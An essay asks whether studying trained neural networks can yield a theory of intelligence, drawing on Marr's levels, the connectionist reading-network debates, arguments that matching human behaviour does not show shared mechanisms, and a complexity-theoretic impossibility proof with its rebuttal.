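# Can a theory of intelligence be obtained by studying artificial neural networks?

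## What a trained network is and what a theory of intelligence would explain

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Engineers decide how to arrange the units. An automatic procedure then uses examples to adjust the weights until the program does some task well. The result is a trained network. The idea dates from the 1940s, and trained networks now recognise objects in photographs, beat the best human players at Go, write software and prove theorems. Nobody wrote down the procedures they use to do these things. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and philosophy disagree about whether studying trained networks could produce a theory of intelligence or only more machines that work.

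A clear case of the puzzle arose in mathematics in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Within a day, Lean users had certified it as correct in a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No readable paper came with the proof, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. The checks establish that the code proves the statement, as Torres (2026) points out in *No. 035*, an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track, but they do not explain the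 proof.

Mathematicians knew that the proof was right before they knew why it worked. They know even less about Claude, the system that helped find it. Anthropic can inspect all of Claude's weights, but no one can yet tell from them how the model arrived at a useful idea in number theory.

### One step of training

A network with six weights, trained to add two numbers, is enough to show how a network learns. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which an input layer receives the data, one or more hidden layers process it, and an output layer gives the response. The six-weight network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and sums the results. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero.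 The output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

Suppose the first hidden unit starts with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the second starts with 1 and −1, and each connection to the output starts with a weight of 1. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the first hidden unit computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The second computes 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1, so it sends zero. The network outputs 1.5, but the right answer is 3.

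The loss measures how wrong the answer is. Here it is the squared error, (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, using each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1.5 − 3) = −3, and multiplying −3 by the rate at which the output changes with a weight gives that weight's gradient. For instance, the first hidden unit's value is 1.5, so the weight from that unit to the output has a gradient of −3 × 1.5 = −4.5. Gradient descent then subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate, here 0.02.

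| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first hidden unit | 0.5 | −3 | 0.56 |
| Second input to first hidden unit | 0.5 | −6 | 0.62 |
| First input to second hidden unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second input to second hidden unit | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| First hidden unit to output | 1 | −4.5 | 1.09 |
| Second hidden unit to output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second hidden unit's output was zero, so small changes to its weights would have made no difference, and the step left them unchanged. Given 1 and 2 again, the network now outputs 1.09 × (0.56 × 1 + 0.62 × 2), or about 1.96, and the loss has dropped from 2.25 to 1.08. Further steps, on other pairs of numbers, would reduce it more.

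For a network of any size, the rule is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of gradients and η is the learning rate. A large language model such as Claude is a network with billions of weights that learns by the same sort of update. In the first stage of training, its loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text.

### What the designers know

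Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a trained network: an architecture (the arrangement of units), a set of data, an objective (the loss to be reduced), and a learning rule with its starting weights and settings. People choose the architecture, the objective and the rule, and they can inspect all the data. They can also record every weight, unit activity and gradient throughout training. Few natural systems can be measured so thoroughly. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to understanding networks is complexity, because the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to follow. They grant that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks perform so well.

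The designers of a network usually do not know what algorithm it has learned, meaning the procedure that the finished network carries out, or why that procedure generalises. A procedure generalises when it gives good answers on inputs that were not in the training data.

The little adding network shows how a perfect score can hide both. Suppose all the training examples are pairs of positive numbers. Training might end with weights of 1 and 1 on the first hidden unit, which computes the whole sum, while the second contributes nothing. Or it might end with each hidden unit copying one of the numbers and the output unit adding the copies. Both networks give the same outputs on positive numbers, with a loss of zero. But given 3 and −1, the first correctly outputs 2, while the second outputs 3 because its second hidden unit turns −1 into zero. The networks have the same architecture, data, objective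 and learning rule, and differ only in their weights. Six weights are few enough that anyone can see how each network works, but inspecting several billion doesn't help without some idea of what to look for.

In an interview for *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), safety researcher Alex Mallen said of the work, "you're sort of growing it". VandeHei and Allen report that every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to find out what its own models are doing.

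How much remains unknown is disputed. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, has argued that individual units in language models are easier to interpret than most researchers assumed, and that most units respond in only one identifiable kind of context. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) considers the work well thought through but adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

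### Marr's levels and the pocket calculator

The vision scientist David Marr found the same gap in the study of the brain. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) complained that physiologists had learned a great deal about single neurons but very little about what the circuits meant, and that they described how cells behave without explaining it. He proposed studying any information-processing system at several levels, at first four and later three. The three levels are what the system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how it is physically implemented.

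For a pocket calculator, the first answer is arithmetic, and a shopping bill needs addition in particular. Marr explained why with the example of a shop's cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing extra, the order in which goods reach the till should not matter, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets these requirements, but multiplication does not, since a free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. The second answer might be the method children learn, working from the right-hand digit and carrying, or a method for binary numbers. The third might be transistors or gears. The levels are only loosely connected, so one computation can have many algorithms. In 1976 Marr illustrated this with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A digital computer does it in a series of arithmetical steps, and a laser with photographic plates does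 it optically.

A description of a system can be complete at the bottom level and still lack the top level. Nicholas Carlini came close to demonstrating this in *Gate-level emulation of an Intel 4004 in 4004 bytes of C* (2025), which simulates the chips of a 1970s desk calculator, the Busicom 141-PF, as a circuit of roughly 200,000 logic gates. Each gate does something trivial, such as outputting 1 when both of its inputs are 1. The program's main loop repeatedly computes each gate's output from its inputs, and the simulated machine runs the calculator's original software and prints correct results. Carlini needed the concept of addition to design the circuit, which includes a reusable block for adding binary digits, but the loop doesn't use that concept. Someone given only the list of gates could run the loop and get every sum right without ever learning that the machine adds.

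Having the weights of a trained network is much like having the calculator's list of gates. Both are algorithms in the sense that a person with enough paper could follow them, but the list of gates leaves out which signals stand for which digits and why the steps come in that order. A worse difficulty is that, unlike the calculator, a trained network has no designers who could explain its algorithm. The loss function doesn't settle Marr's first question either, because it only defines what training rewarded. The two adding networks above had the same loss while computing different functions.

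### Four things people call a theory of intelligence

Strictly, a theory of intelligence is a set of general principles that explain why some systems can solve many kinds of problems, and that hold beyond the particular system studied. In practice, people use this phrase and similar ones for at least four things. Recognizing objects by sight is a convenient example, since people, animals and networks can all do it.

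A theory might say what any system must do to recognise a chair. The image of a chair changes with the light and the angle while the chair stays the same, so the theory would have to say what in the image remains constant enough to use, and which assumptions about the world make the problem solvable. This is Marr's top level, and it applies equally to brains and machines. (Marr allowed that some abilities may have no compact theory of this kind.)

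A theory might instead explain how people and other animals recognise chairs. It would have to account for their mistakes, their speed, what their neurons do, and how infants acquire the ability. A method that no animal uses would not help, even if it worked perfectly.

A theory might instead explain how networks learn. It would explain why a network trained by gradient descent on labelled photographs can recognise new ones, and how the result depends on the amount of data or the size of the network. Simon and colleagues want such a mathematical theory and propose calling it learning mechanics.

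Last, a theory might explain what one particular trained network computes and which internal parts do it. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do this by examining and altering a network's insides to recover the algorithm it learned. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long worked towards a full understanding of networks but has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety sooner. On a smaller scale, Goodfire found a general-purpose addition module in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with about eight billion weights. The module represents numbers as positions on circles, and the model uses it for questions about days and months as well as for other sums.

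An account of a single network is not a theory of intelligence in the strict sense, but it could contribute to one if separately trained networks tend to learn the same mechanisms, a hypothesis known as universality.

### Predicting, controlling and explaining

It is easy to mistake success at one of these for success at another, and Goodfire's addition module illustrates how they differ. Suppose someone asks Llama which day comes five days after Saturday. One can predict the answer by running a second copy of the model, or by asking the question a hundred times and counting how often it answers "Thursday", without understanding how the model reaches that answer.

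Control requires a way to change the model's answer. Goodfire's researchers had one, since altering the circular patterns inside the model changed what it did. But a person might find such a method by trial and error and still have no idea why it works.

An explanation describes the mechanism that an intervention acts on. Here, it would be roughly that the model places numbers on circles, which suit quantities that repeat, such as weekdays, and that one module does the adding for several kinds of question. We could use this explanation to predict which other answers should change when the module changes and which should stay the same. Goodfire's intervention is evidence for it, because a circle that was only a by-product of how the researchers plotted their data would have had no effect on the model's behaviour.

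The main positions on trained networks and intelligence differ partly over which kind of theory they mean. Some critics, who usually mean a theory of human minds, hold that a working network is no more a theory than the thing it imitates. Christopher Green's paper *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* takes its standard from classical genetics, where each gene was accepted because it accounted for a particular trait. Others, also concerned with human minds, hold that a network can match human performance by means unlike ours. A third group wants an account of what any intelligent system must do, and holds that the right concepts have to come before the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Artificial Addition* illustrates this with an imagined world whose engineers try to build calculators without understanding addition.

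Those on the other side hold that people often build things before they can explain them. They tend to start with an account of learning, or of particular networks, and expect general principles to come out of it. Simon and colleagues go further and hold that a science of how networks learn is already taking shape. Millière makes the more modest claim that advances in engineering can inform the study of human cognition, even though it is still unknown whether networks and people share their mechanisms.

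## The argument that a working network is not a theory

In the 1980s many psychologists took up small neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, describes its appeal. Earlier programs had stored knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. They often crashed when some information was missing, could hardly learn a new subject from scratch, and coped badly with situations their programmers had not foreseen. Networks did better in all these respects. The critics mostly accepted this, but denied that a network that does what a mind does is thereby a theory of the mind.

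### A network that learned to read aloud

Much of the argument concerned a network that read English words aloud. English spelling follows patterns but often breaks them. GAVE, SAVE and CAVE rhyme, but HAVE does not rhyme with them. On the standard account, the dual-route model, readers use spelling-to-sound rules to pronounce made-up words such as "slint" and a mental dictionary to pronounce exceptions such as "yacht". In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart recalls having argued that no single procedure could read both kinds of word accurately.

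Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, built a network that turned spelling into sound by a single procedure, with no dictionary and no rules. It had 400 input units for spelling, 200 hidden units, 460 output units for sound, and about 250,000 weights. The input units coded each word as overlapping groups of three letters. MAKE became MAK and AKE, plus two groups that marked the beginning and end of the word. Each group switched on about 20 input units. The output units coded groups of three sounds in a similar way. The weights started random, and gradient descent adjusted them after each word.

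Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network for 150,000 trials on 2,897 one-syllable words, presenting common words more often. They scored an output as correct if it was closer to the correct pronunciation than to any alternative that differed by one sound. The network failed on 77 words, or 2.7%. Fourteen of these errors came from the researchers' mistakes in coding the pronunciations, and in a few of those cases the network produced the right pronunciation despite being trained on a wrong one. For example, they had miscoded JAYS, but the network still pronounced it correctly because of what it had learned from words like DAYS.

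The network also resembled human readers in ways nobody had trained into it. It gave BROOCH the vowel of BROOM, the kind of mistake children make when learning to read. Its output was less accurate for words that people are slower to pronounce. In most of the simulations, the delay before people spoke, in milliseconds, was about ten times the network's error score plus 500 to 600. When Seidenberg and McClelland trained a version with fewer hidden units, its output resembled that of many dyslexic readers.

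### Neither a theory nor a simulation of one

The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories.

A program for the dual-route model simulates a theory that already exists, but a trained network might not simulate a theory at all. The programmer of the dual-route model writes one part for the rules and another for the dictionary, and running the program shows whether the theory could work and which details it left out. In a trained network, gradient descent determines the procedure. Coltheart therefore distinguishes the network architecture, which the designers plan, from the functional architecture, which is the division of labour that the network learns. Psychologists care about the functional architecture because whether people read by one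 route or two is a question about how the work is divided.

In 1993 David Plaut and McClelland trained a new reading network and examined whether training had produced a version of the dual-route model, with some hidden units serving as a dictionary and others encoding general rules. They found no hidden units reserved for exceptions. Coltheart objected that the network had only 100 hidden units and the training words included about 700 exceptions, so it could not have given each exception its own unit. The number of hidden units was arbitrary, and with more of them the network might have learned to read differently. Although their program could read, Plaut and McClelland still had to investigate whether their claim about reading was true of it.

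McCloskey's more hopeful suggestion, as Green reports it, was to use networks as biologists use laboratory animals. Researchers know a network's structure exactly, can do things to it that they could never do to a person, and can try to apply the results to people. Green objects that rats share much of our physiology and evolutionary history, which justifies inferences from rats to people, while nothing comparable links us to networks. He adds that running a network is only working out some mathematics, whose result could not have been different. This is true but a weak objection, since it applies equally to computer models of the weather, and forecasters learn a lot from those. The lack of shared ancestry is a more serious problem, because it means that modellers need evidence that networks resemble people, such as the dyslexia result, before they can generalise from one to the other.

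### Every part must earn its place

Green, a psychologist at York University in Toronto, had already set out his own case in 1998, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*. It has three steps:

1. Every entity that a theory postulates has to earn its place by accounting for something in particular.
2. The entities in a network are its units and connections, and a single hidden unit accounts for nothing in particular.
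3. Therefore, when a network fits the data, the fit confirms no particular feature of the network.

Green takes his standard from psychology as well as from genetics. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of memory contains a short-term store and a long-term store. Without either one, the model fails in a specific, predictable way. One program for grammar has a rule called ATTACH-NOUN, without which nouns would never join noun phrases and the sentences would be ungrammatical. But if someone asks why a network has a unit 123, Green thinks the right answer is probably "No reason in particular", because the network would do just as well without it.

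Green then imagines a network of 326 units that correctly predicts how people perform some mental task. When the two-store model of memory predicts well, that is evidence for two stores. By the same reasoning, the network's success should be evidence that exactly 326 units govern the task, which Green calls ridiculous. Nobody knows what the units are units of, and 325 or 350 of them might have worked as well. A modeller could reply that only the general type of network matters. Green considers this claim too weak to have much scientific value, and cites Karl Popper's view that scientists should put forward bold conjectures that a test could refute.

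Green's other example is a historian who trains a network on political uprisings. The inputs encode such things as the state of the economy, the morale of the population and the political ideas of the time. The outputs are possible outcomes, ranging from a revolution to a failed revolt. Between them are 72 hidden units. The simulation works very well and even gets the order of events right, but the historian can say only that the hidden units encode "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation of the time". Green says he might have had a case if the units had stood for leaders or parties. As it is, he has learned very little about revolution. Green concludes that a simulation increases our knowledge only if someone can interpret its internal activity.

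The historian may have learned more than Green allows. If his network correctly predicts uprisings that were not in its training data, the inputs contain enough information to predict them. He could then retrain the network without the economic figures to see whether they matter. That would tell him something about revolutions, though not how they come about. If the network only reproduces the uprisings it trained on, it may have memorised them, and Green is right.

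Green also suspects that networks succeed where symbolic models fail partly because they have so many adjustable numbers, and a model with enough of those can fit almost anything. This is a fair worry about the historian, but it is weaker against the reading network. Training fitted that network's 250,000 weights to English pronunciation and used no data on how fast people read, so the weights could not have been tuned to match the differences between words in human reading times. Seidenberg and McClelland did let the constant in their formula for reading times vary between experiments, but they chose few settings by hand, chiefly the learning rate, the number of hidden units and two numbers in the spelling code, and their initial choices worked well.

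### Where the theory lies

Psycoloquy (1998) published a longer version of Green's paper, which drew more than a dozen commentaries and replies. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, objected that Green had looked for the theory in the wrong place: "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models." Goldsmith argued that a modeller's theory is the set of claims in the article that describes the network, and that the network helps the modeller develop and test them.

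Goldsmith draws on a distinction Seidenberg made in 1993. A descriptive theory organises the results of experiments on some task and predicts new ones. An explanatory theory derives such results from "a small set of concepts that are independently motivated", meaning that there are reasons to accept the concepts apart from the task. For reading, the concepts would be general principles about how networks learn and represent things, which the modeller would combine with facts about English spelling. Seidenberg used both to derive claims about readers, for example that they store no separate entry for each word and that one mechanism handles regular words, exceptions and made-up words. These claims are not about units or weights, so it does not matter that unit 123 has no function of its own.

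This reply concedes McCloskey's main point, that the network is not the theory, which some modellers had never denied. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, described modelling as a way to find out what general principles imply for experiments, and McClelland (2009) treated models as explorations of ideas about the mind. But if a network performs well, the modeller still has to show that this is because of the principles in the article and not some arbitrary choice, such as the number of hidden units.

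Goldsmith's best example shows how to do this. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that brain damage can cause, confuse words that look alike and also words with related meanings, so they might read "cat" as "cot" or as "dog". Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice had reproduced this combination of errors by damaging a trained network. In 1993 Plaut and Shallice varied the number of units, the layers, the connections, the training procedure and the way of measuring errors, and the combination persisted through nearly all the changes. In all the successful networks, each word's meaning formed an attractor, a pattern of activity towards which similar patterns settle. Green treats optional features as a defect in a model, but Plaut and Shallice used them to find the explanation, by ruling out whatever they could change without affecting the result.

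The same reasoning applies to the number of hidden units in the reading network. Removing one of the 200 units would probably make little difference, but training with a smaller number produced dyslexic reading. So the network's success is not evidence for exactly 200 units, but it does support the claim that a reader with too little capacity will make certain kinds of errors.

Others say the theory consists of the architecture, the objective and the data. Seidenberg and McClelland came close to this when they attributed their network's performance largely to the words it learned from, its learning rule and its architecture. Green finds this sort of claim too weak, but in the case of reading it had testable consequences. Coltheart had said that a single procedure could not read both exception words and made-up words. He accepts that a network which reads both correctly would defeat this argument,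 and that experiments on human readers would then have to decide between one route and two. A network could defeat the argument even if nobody understood how it worked, so Green's condition is too strict as a general rule.

The 1989 network read made-up words poorly. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) responded in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* with codes for letters and sounds that better captured the structure of English, but they kept the connectionist approach. Although a follower of Popper might complain that they gave up only what the approach could do without, the failure pointed to a particular feature of the model. According to Green's argument, we should not be able to learn anything so specific from how well a network fits the data.

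Green also considers a defence that compares network research to early atomic theory. Physicists explained visible matter by postulating vast numbers of atoms whose nature was mostly unknown, and the defence holds that new research programmes deserve some time to establish themselves. Green admits he has no conclusive argument against the comparison but gives it little weight. He replies that we know roughly what atoms are and where to find them, since anyone who could look closely enough at an object would see them. But no one knows where to look for the units of a network unless they are neurons or other pieces of the brain.

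That is a good reason to doubt that the units are real parts of a mind, but it does not show that a theory must justify every individual entity. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and removing any one of them would have no measurable effect on the pressure. We still have excellent evidence for the theory of gases, which is about molecules in general and not about molecule 123. However, physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and connectionists in 1998 had no comparable way to derive the reading of words from the behaviour of units. With their proposed learning mechanics, Simon and colleagues are trying to supply derivations of this kind.

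Green saw only one solution at the time, which was to treat networks as literal models of the brain. That would require modellers to drop features that real neurons lack. In most networks, for example, a unit can excite some of its neighbours and inhibit others, but few neurons in mammals do both. Opie (1998), in *Connectionist modelling strategies*, proposed treating networks as idealised models instead, much as physicists work with frictionless surfaces. Green replied that this was acceptable as long as modellers eventually put back what they had left out. He also noted that if one unit can stand for a whole circuit of neurons, symbolic models could be linked to the brain in the same way, because circuits of neurons can also carry out logical operations.

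### Networks with billions of weights

Making networks larger does not answer Green's objection. Millière argues that modern networks, with far more computing power, have overcome in practice many of the limits that critics once attributed to connectionism. This is a good reply to people who doubted that networks could do much. But Green's imaginary historian already has a network that works very well, and he cannot explain why it does.

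Green's claim about single units is at least as plausible now as when he made it, since deleting one weight out of billions would rarely make a noticeable difference. His complaint that claims about architecture are too weak is less convincing now. *The New Associationism* points out that the recent successes belong to many-layered networks trained with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, and typically to a few specific designs. An experiment can disprove the claim that one of these designs can learn a certain ability from certain data and that another cannot. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) cites a stronger claim by the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who argues that the architectures behind large language models are currently our best theories of natural language.

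The worry that a network can fit anything has become more serious, partly because of the number of weights and partly because of what networks are now trained to do. The reading network was never trained on data about how quickly people read, so it passed a real test when it matched human reading times. But a language model is trained to predict text that people wrote. Any resemblance between its writing and ours is largely what the training aimed for, so it tells us less about whether the model works as we do.

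In 2001 Green called the units and connections of networks "strictly speaking, uninterpretable", which would seem to rule networks out as theories for good. In 1998 he had written only that no workable interpretation had appeared so far, apart from treating the units as neurons. Goldsmith answered that nothing in principle limits how well people can understand a network's workings. Later evidence favours Green's more cautious 1998 wording. The addition module that Goodfire found in Llama has an identifiable function, much like the ATTACH-NOUN rule. The module is larger than a single unit, so Green could be right about units but wrong about networks.

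Even if the network were completely interpreted, the theory would be the interpretation, not the network. It would describe an algorithm that people could state, test and look for elsewhere. McCloskey was right about that, but it is less of an objection now that people want to understand networks for their own sake, as biologists do rats. In 1989 the reading network mattered mainly as a model of human readers. A network that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would need explaining whether or not it resembled a mathematician. But a theory of how one network works would be a theory of human thought only if people used the same algorithm.

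## The argument that matching human performance explains nothing about minds

The usual reason to suspect that a trained network and a human mind use the same algorithm is that the network makes the same choices as people, or that its internal activity rises and falls with activity in the brain. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, have argued with colleagues that inferring a shared algorithm from such similarities is a mistake. They also argue that networks match people much less well than they seem to, and that how networks work is less mysterious than many researchers claim. Their argument against the inference is strong, and it does not depend on these other two claims.

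### Two clocks

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how neuroscientists reason when they use networks as models of the brain. In a typical study, researchers show photographs to people in a brain scanner, show the same photographs to a network, find that the two sets of activity correlate, and conclude that the network explains what the brain is doing. The reasoning seems to be:

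1. If a network works like the mind, it will match data from people.
2. This network matches the data.
3. Therefore, this network works like the mind.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, even if both are true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because a water main may have burst. The argument would be valid if the first premise were reversed, so that any network that matches the data must work like the mind. Guest and Martin doubt that anyone in the field believes the reversed premise about something as complicated as a brain, although published claims often seem to depend on it.

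They also noticed that researchers treat failures differently from matches. Changing the pixels of a photograph in ways that people can't see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. If a good match showed that a network worked like us, a mismatch this bad should show that it didn't. Researchers tend to conclude instead that the network needs different training or a better design, which is sometimes reasonable, since the fault could lie in the training photographs. But failures are logically the better evidence. If a network that works like the mind must match the data, then one that doesn't match doesn't work like the mind, at least in whatever respect caused the mismatch.

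Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a fact called multiple realisability, so a model that matches human performance may not work the way a mind does. Guest and Martin imagine two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, one containing clockwork and the other a microchip. Taking the clockwork apart would teach us nothing about the chip, and reasoning from the similarity could lead us to conclude that digital clocks need winding because clockwork clocks do. Finding correlations between the clocks' internal parts would not help much either. A brass wheel that turns once a minute would correlate with an electronic counter that resets every sixty seconds, even though the two work differently.

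Most cognitive scientists accept computationalism, the view that we can explain thinking as a kind of computation. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, argue that anyone who accepts it must take seriously multiple realisability, the idea that the same function can run on very different machinery. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, suggest that researchers forget this because they slip into treating the mind as a substance. A good copy of a substance only needs to have the relevant properties. Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, and bone china counted as a success because it had properties such as being white and translucent, even though its makers used ash from cattle bones. But two computational systems can share every property that an experimenter has measured and still use different algorithms.

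### How much a match can show

A match in performance can still be evidence of a shared mechanism. A doctor who infers measles from a rash is also affirming the consequent, and much scientific reasoning has the same form. Guest and Martin grant that inference to the best explanation has this form, and say that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the match would have been if the mechanisms were different.

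Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 10% chance that a network uses the same algorithm as people. If it does, it has a 90% chance of passing some test. If it doesn't, it still has a 45% chance, because many other algorithms could pass the test. Seeing the network pass should raise the psychologist's estimate only from 10% to 18%. But if a network using a different algorithm had only a 1% chance of passing, the same result should raise the estimate to 91%.

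Every working clock tells the time, so checking that a clock does so reveals little about its mechanism. A peculiarity is more informative. A clock that loses a few seconds a day in hot weather probably has a metal pendulum, because metal lengthens as it warms. For the same reason, the reading network's resemblance to dyslexic readers was better evidence than a high score on ordinary words would have been.

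*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses sorting a list as its example of multiple realisability. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Both produce the same list, so we cannot tell from the list which algorithm a machine used. Timing the machine on longer and longer lists would soon distinguish bubble sort from a third method, merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them. For a list of 1,000 items, merge sort needs about 10,000 comparisons, while bubble sort can need almost 500,000. Timing would help much less in telling bubble sort from insertion sort, because they slow down in a similar way, and it would not show whether the machine was made of transistors or water pipes. Van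 Rooij and colleagues point out that the possible theories multiply, because each algorithm could run on many kinds of hardware. Psychologists who compare two or three theories and keep the best one have therefore considered only a tiny sample of the possible theories.

A system can predict what people do without explaining it. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, compare networks to tide tables, which list the height of the sea at a given place for each date and time. Guest points out in a Radboud University press release about the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, that people had such tables long before they knew what caused the tides. Even if a table listed what people do in every situation, we would still want to know why they do it.

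The comparison is fair to anyone who offers a network's predictions as a theory, but less fair to networks as objects of study. A table can be just a list of entries, with no procedure inside it to discover, whereas a network that gives good answers to questions it has never seen must have some procedure for producing them, like the addition module in Llama. Tide tables can also help theorists. They show that high tide comes about fifty minutes later each day, as moonrise does, which is a strong hint about the cause.

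### Dr Ingenia's problem

The argument so far does not rule out a network that matches people. In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues argue that no network does, or will in the foreseeable future. They offer a mathematical proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a system that behaves like a person by training it on examples of human behaviour.

Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, so n measures how complicated situations can be. Another string describes the behaviour. For any situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the smaller set of behaviours that people might actually show. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pair turns up. The task is to find an algorithm A, no longer than some limit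 K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a new situation drawn from the same distribution. The left-hand side is the probability that the algorithm does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of managing this by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat chance.

The margin can be very small, and it may shrink as situations become more complicated, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If the only behaviours are "yes" and "no", one of them is human-like in each situation, and the margin is 1/n², then with n = 100 an algorithm would pass by being right 50.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time, as long as the chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

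Van Rooij and colleagues make other assumptions in Dr Ingenia's favour. They assume that the data contain no errors and that Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a suitable algorithm exists, and it may be one that runs quickly. They require only that the search for it be tractable, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A search that took 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

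According to the Ingenia theorem, no tractable method exists. The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver gets sample yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, and most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no tractable solution.

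Now suppose Dr Ingenia did have a tractable learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, by treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours:

1. Run the learning method on the samples, and limit it to programs of the permitted length.
2. Test the program it finds on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

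If a perfect program exists, the learning method will eventually find one that beats chance, because we assumed it could. If no short program beats chance, the method can't find one. The procedure would therefore quickly give the right answer almost every time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that no existing system can have solved Dr Ingenia's problem, because companies trained all of them in a limited time. The systems must therefore be "decoys", which look human in casual use but depart from human behaviour in an enormous number of situations. They conclude the same about models of a single capacity, such as language or reasoning, because a person can apply each of these to an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not model the mind piece by piece. If engineers could build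 all the pieces and join them together tractably, they would have a tractable way to build the whole, which the argument says is impossible.

### Arbitrary data and human data

The proof is about learning from any distribution of examples that a computer can efficiently sample. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and the proof does not establish that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy (2024) makes this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, and it seems decisive against van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. They introduce D as what people do in various situations, but in their proof D can be almost any distribution, including the specially difficult ones behind Hirahara's result. A learning method might fail on those difficult distributions and still work very well on human data.

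Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that networks can learn. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels that go with the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. It would follow that no one could tractably train a network to label those photographs, but researchers had done so by 2012. The argument would apply equally to learning whether a picture is lighter or darker than a medium grey, which is obviously easy.

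The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. Guerzhoy compares it to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. This is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve only two variables. Deciding whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a formal proof of a given length is also NP-hard, yet mathematicians regularly find proofs, and Alpöge and Claude found one of the Riemann hypothesis.

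Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner could exploit. For example, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. Photographs also have structure, because they contain edges that make up shapes. Learning methods succeed by having an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. A convolutional network does well on photographs because its design suits them. Although no bias suits every possible distribution, Dr Ingenia needs only one that suits human behaviour.

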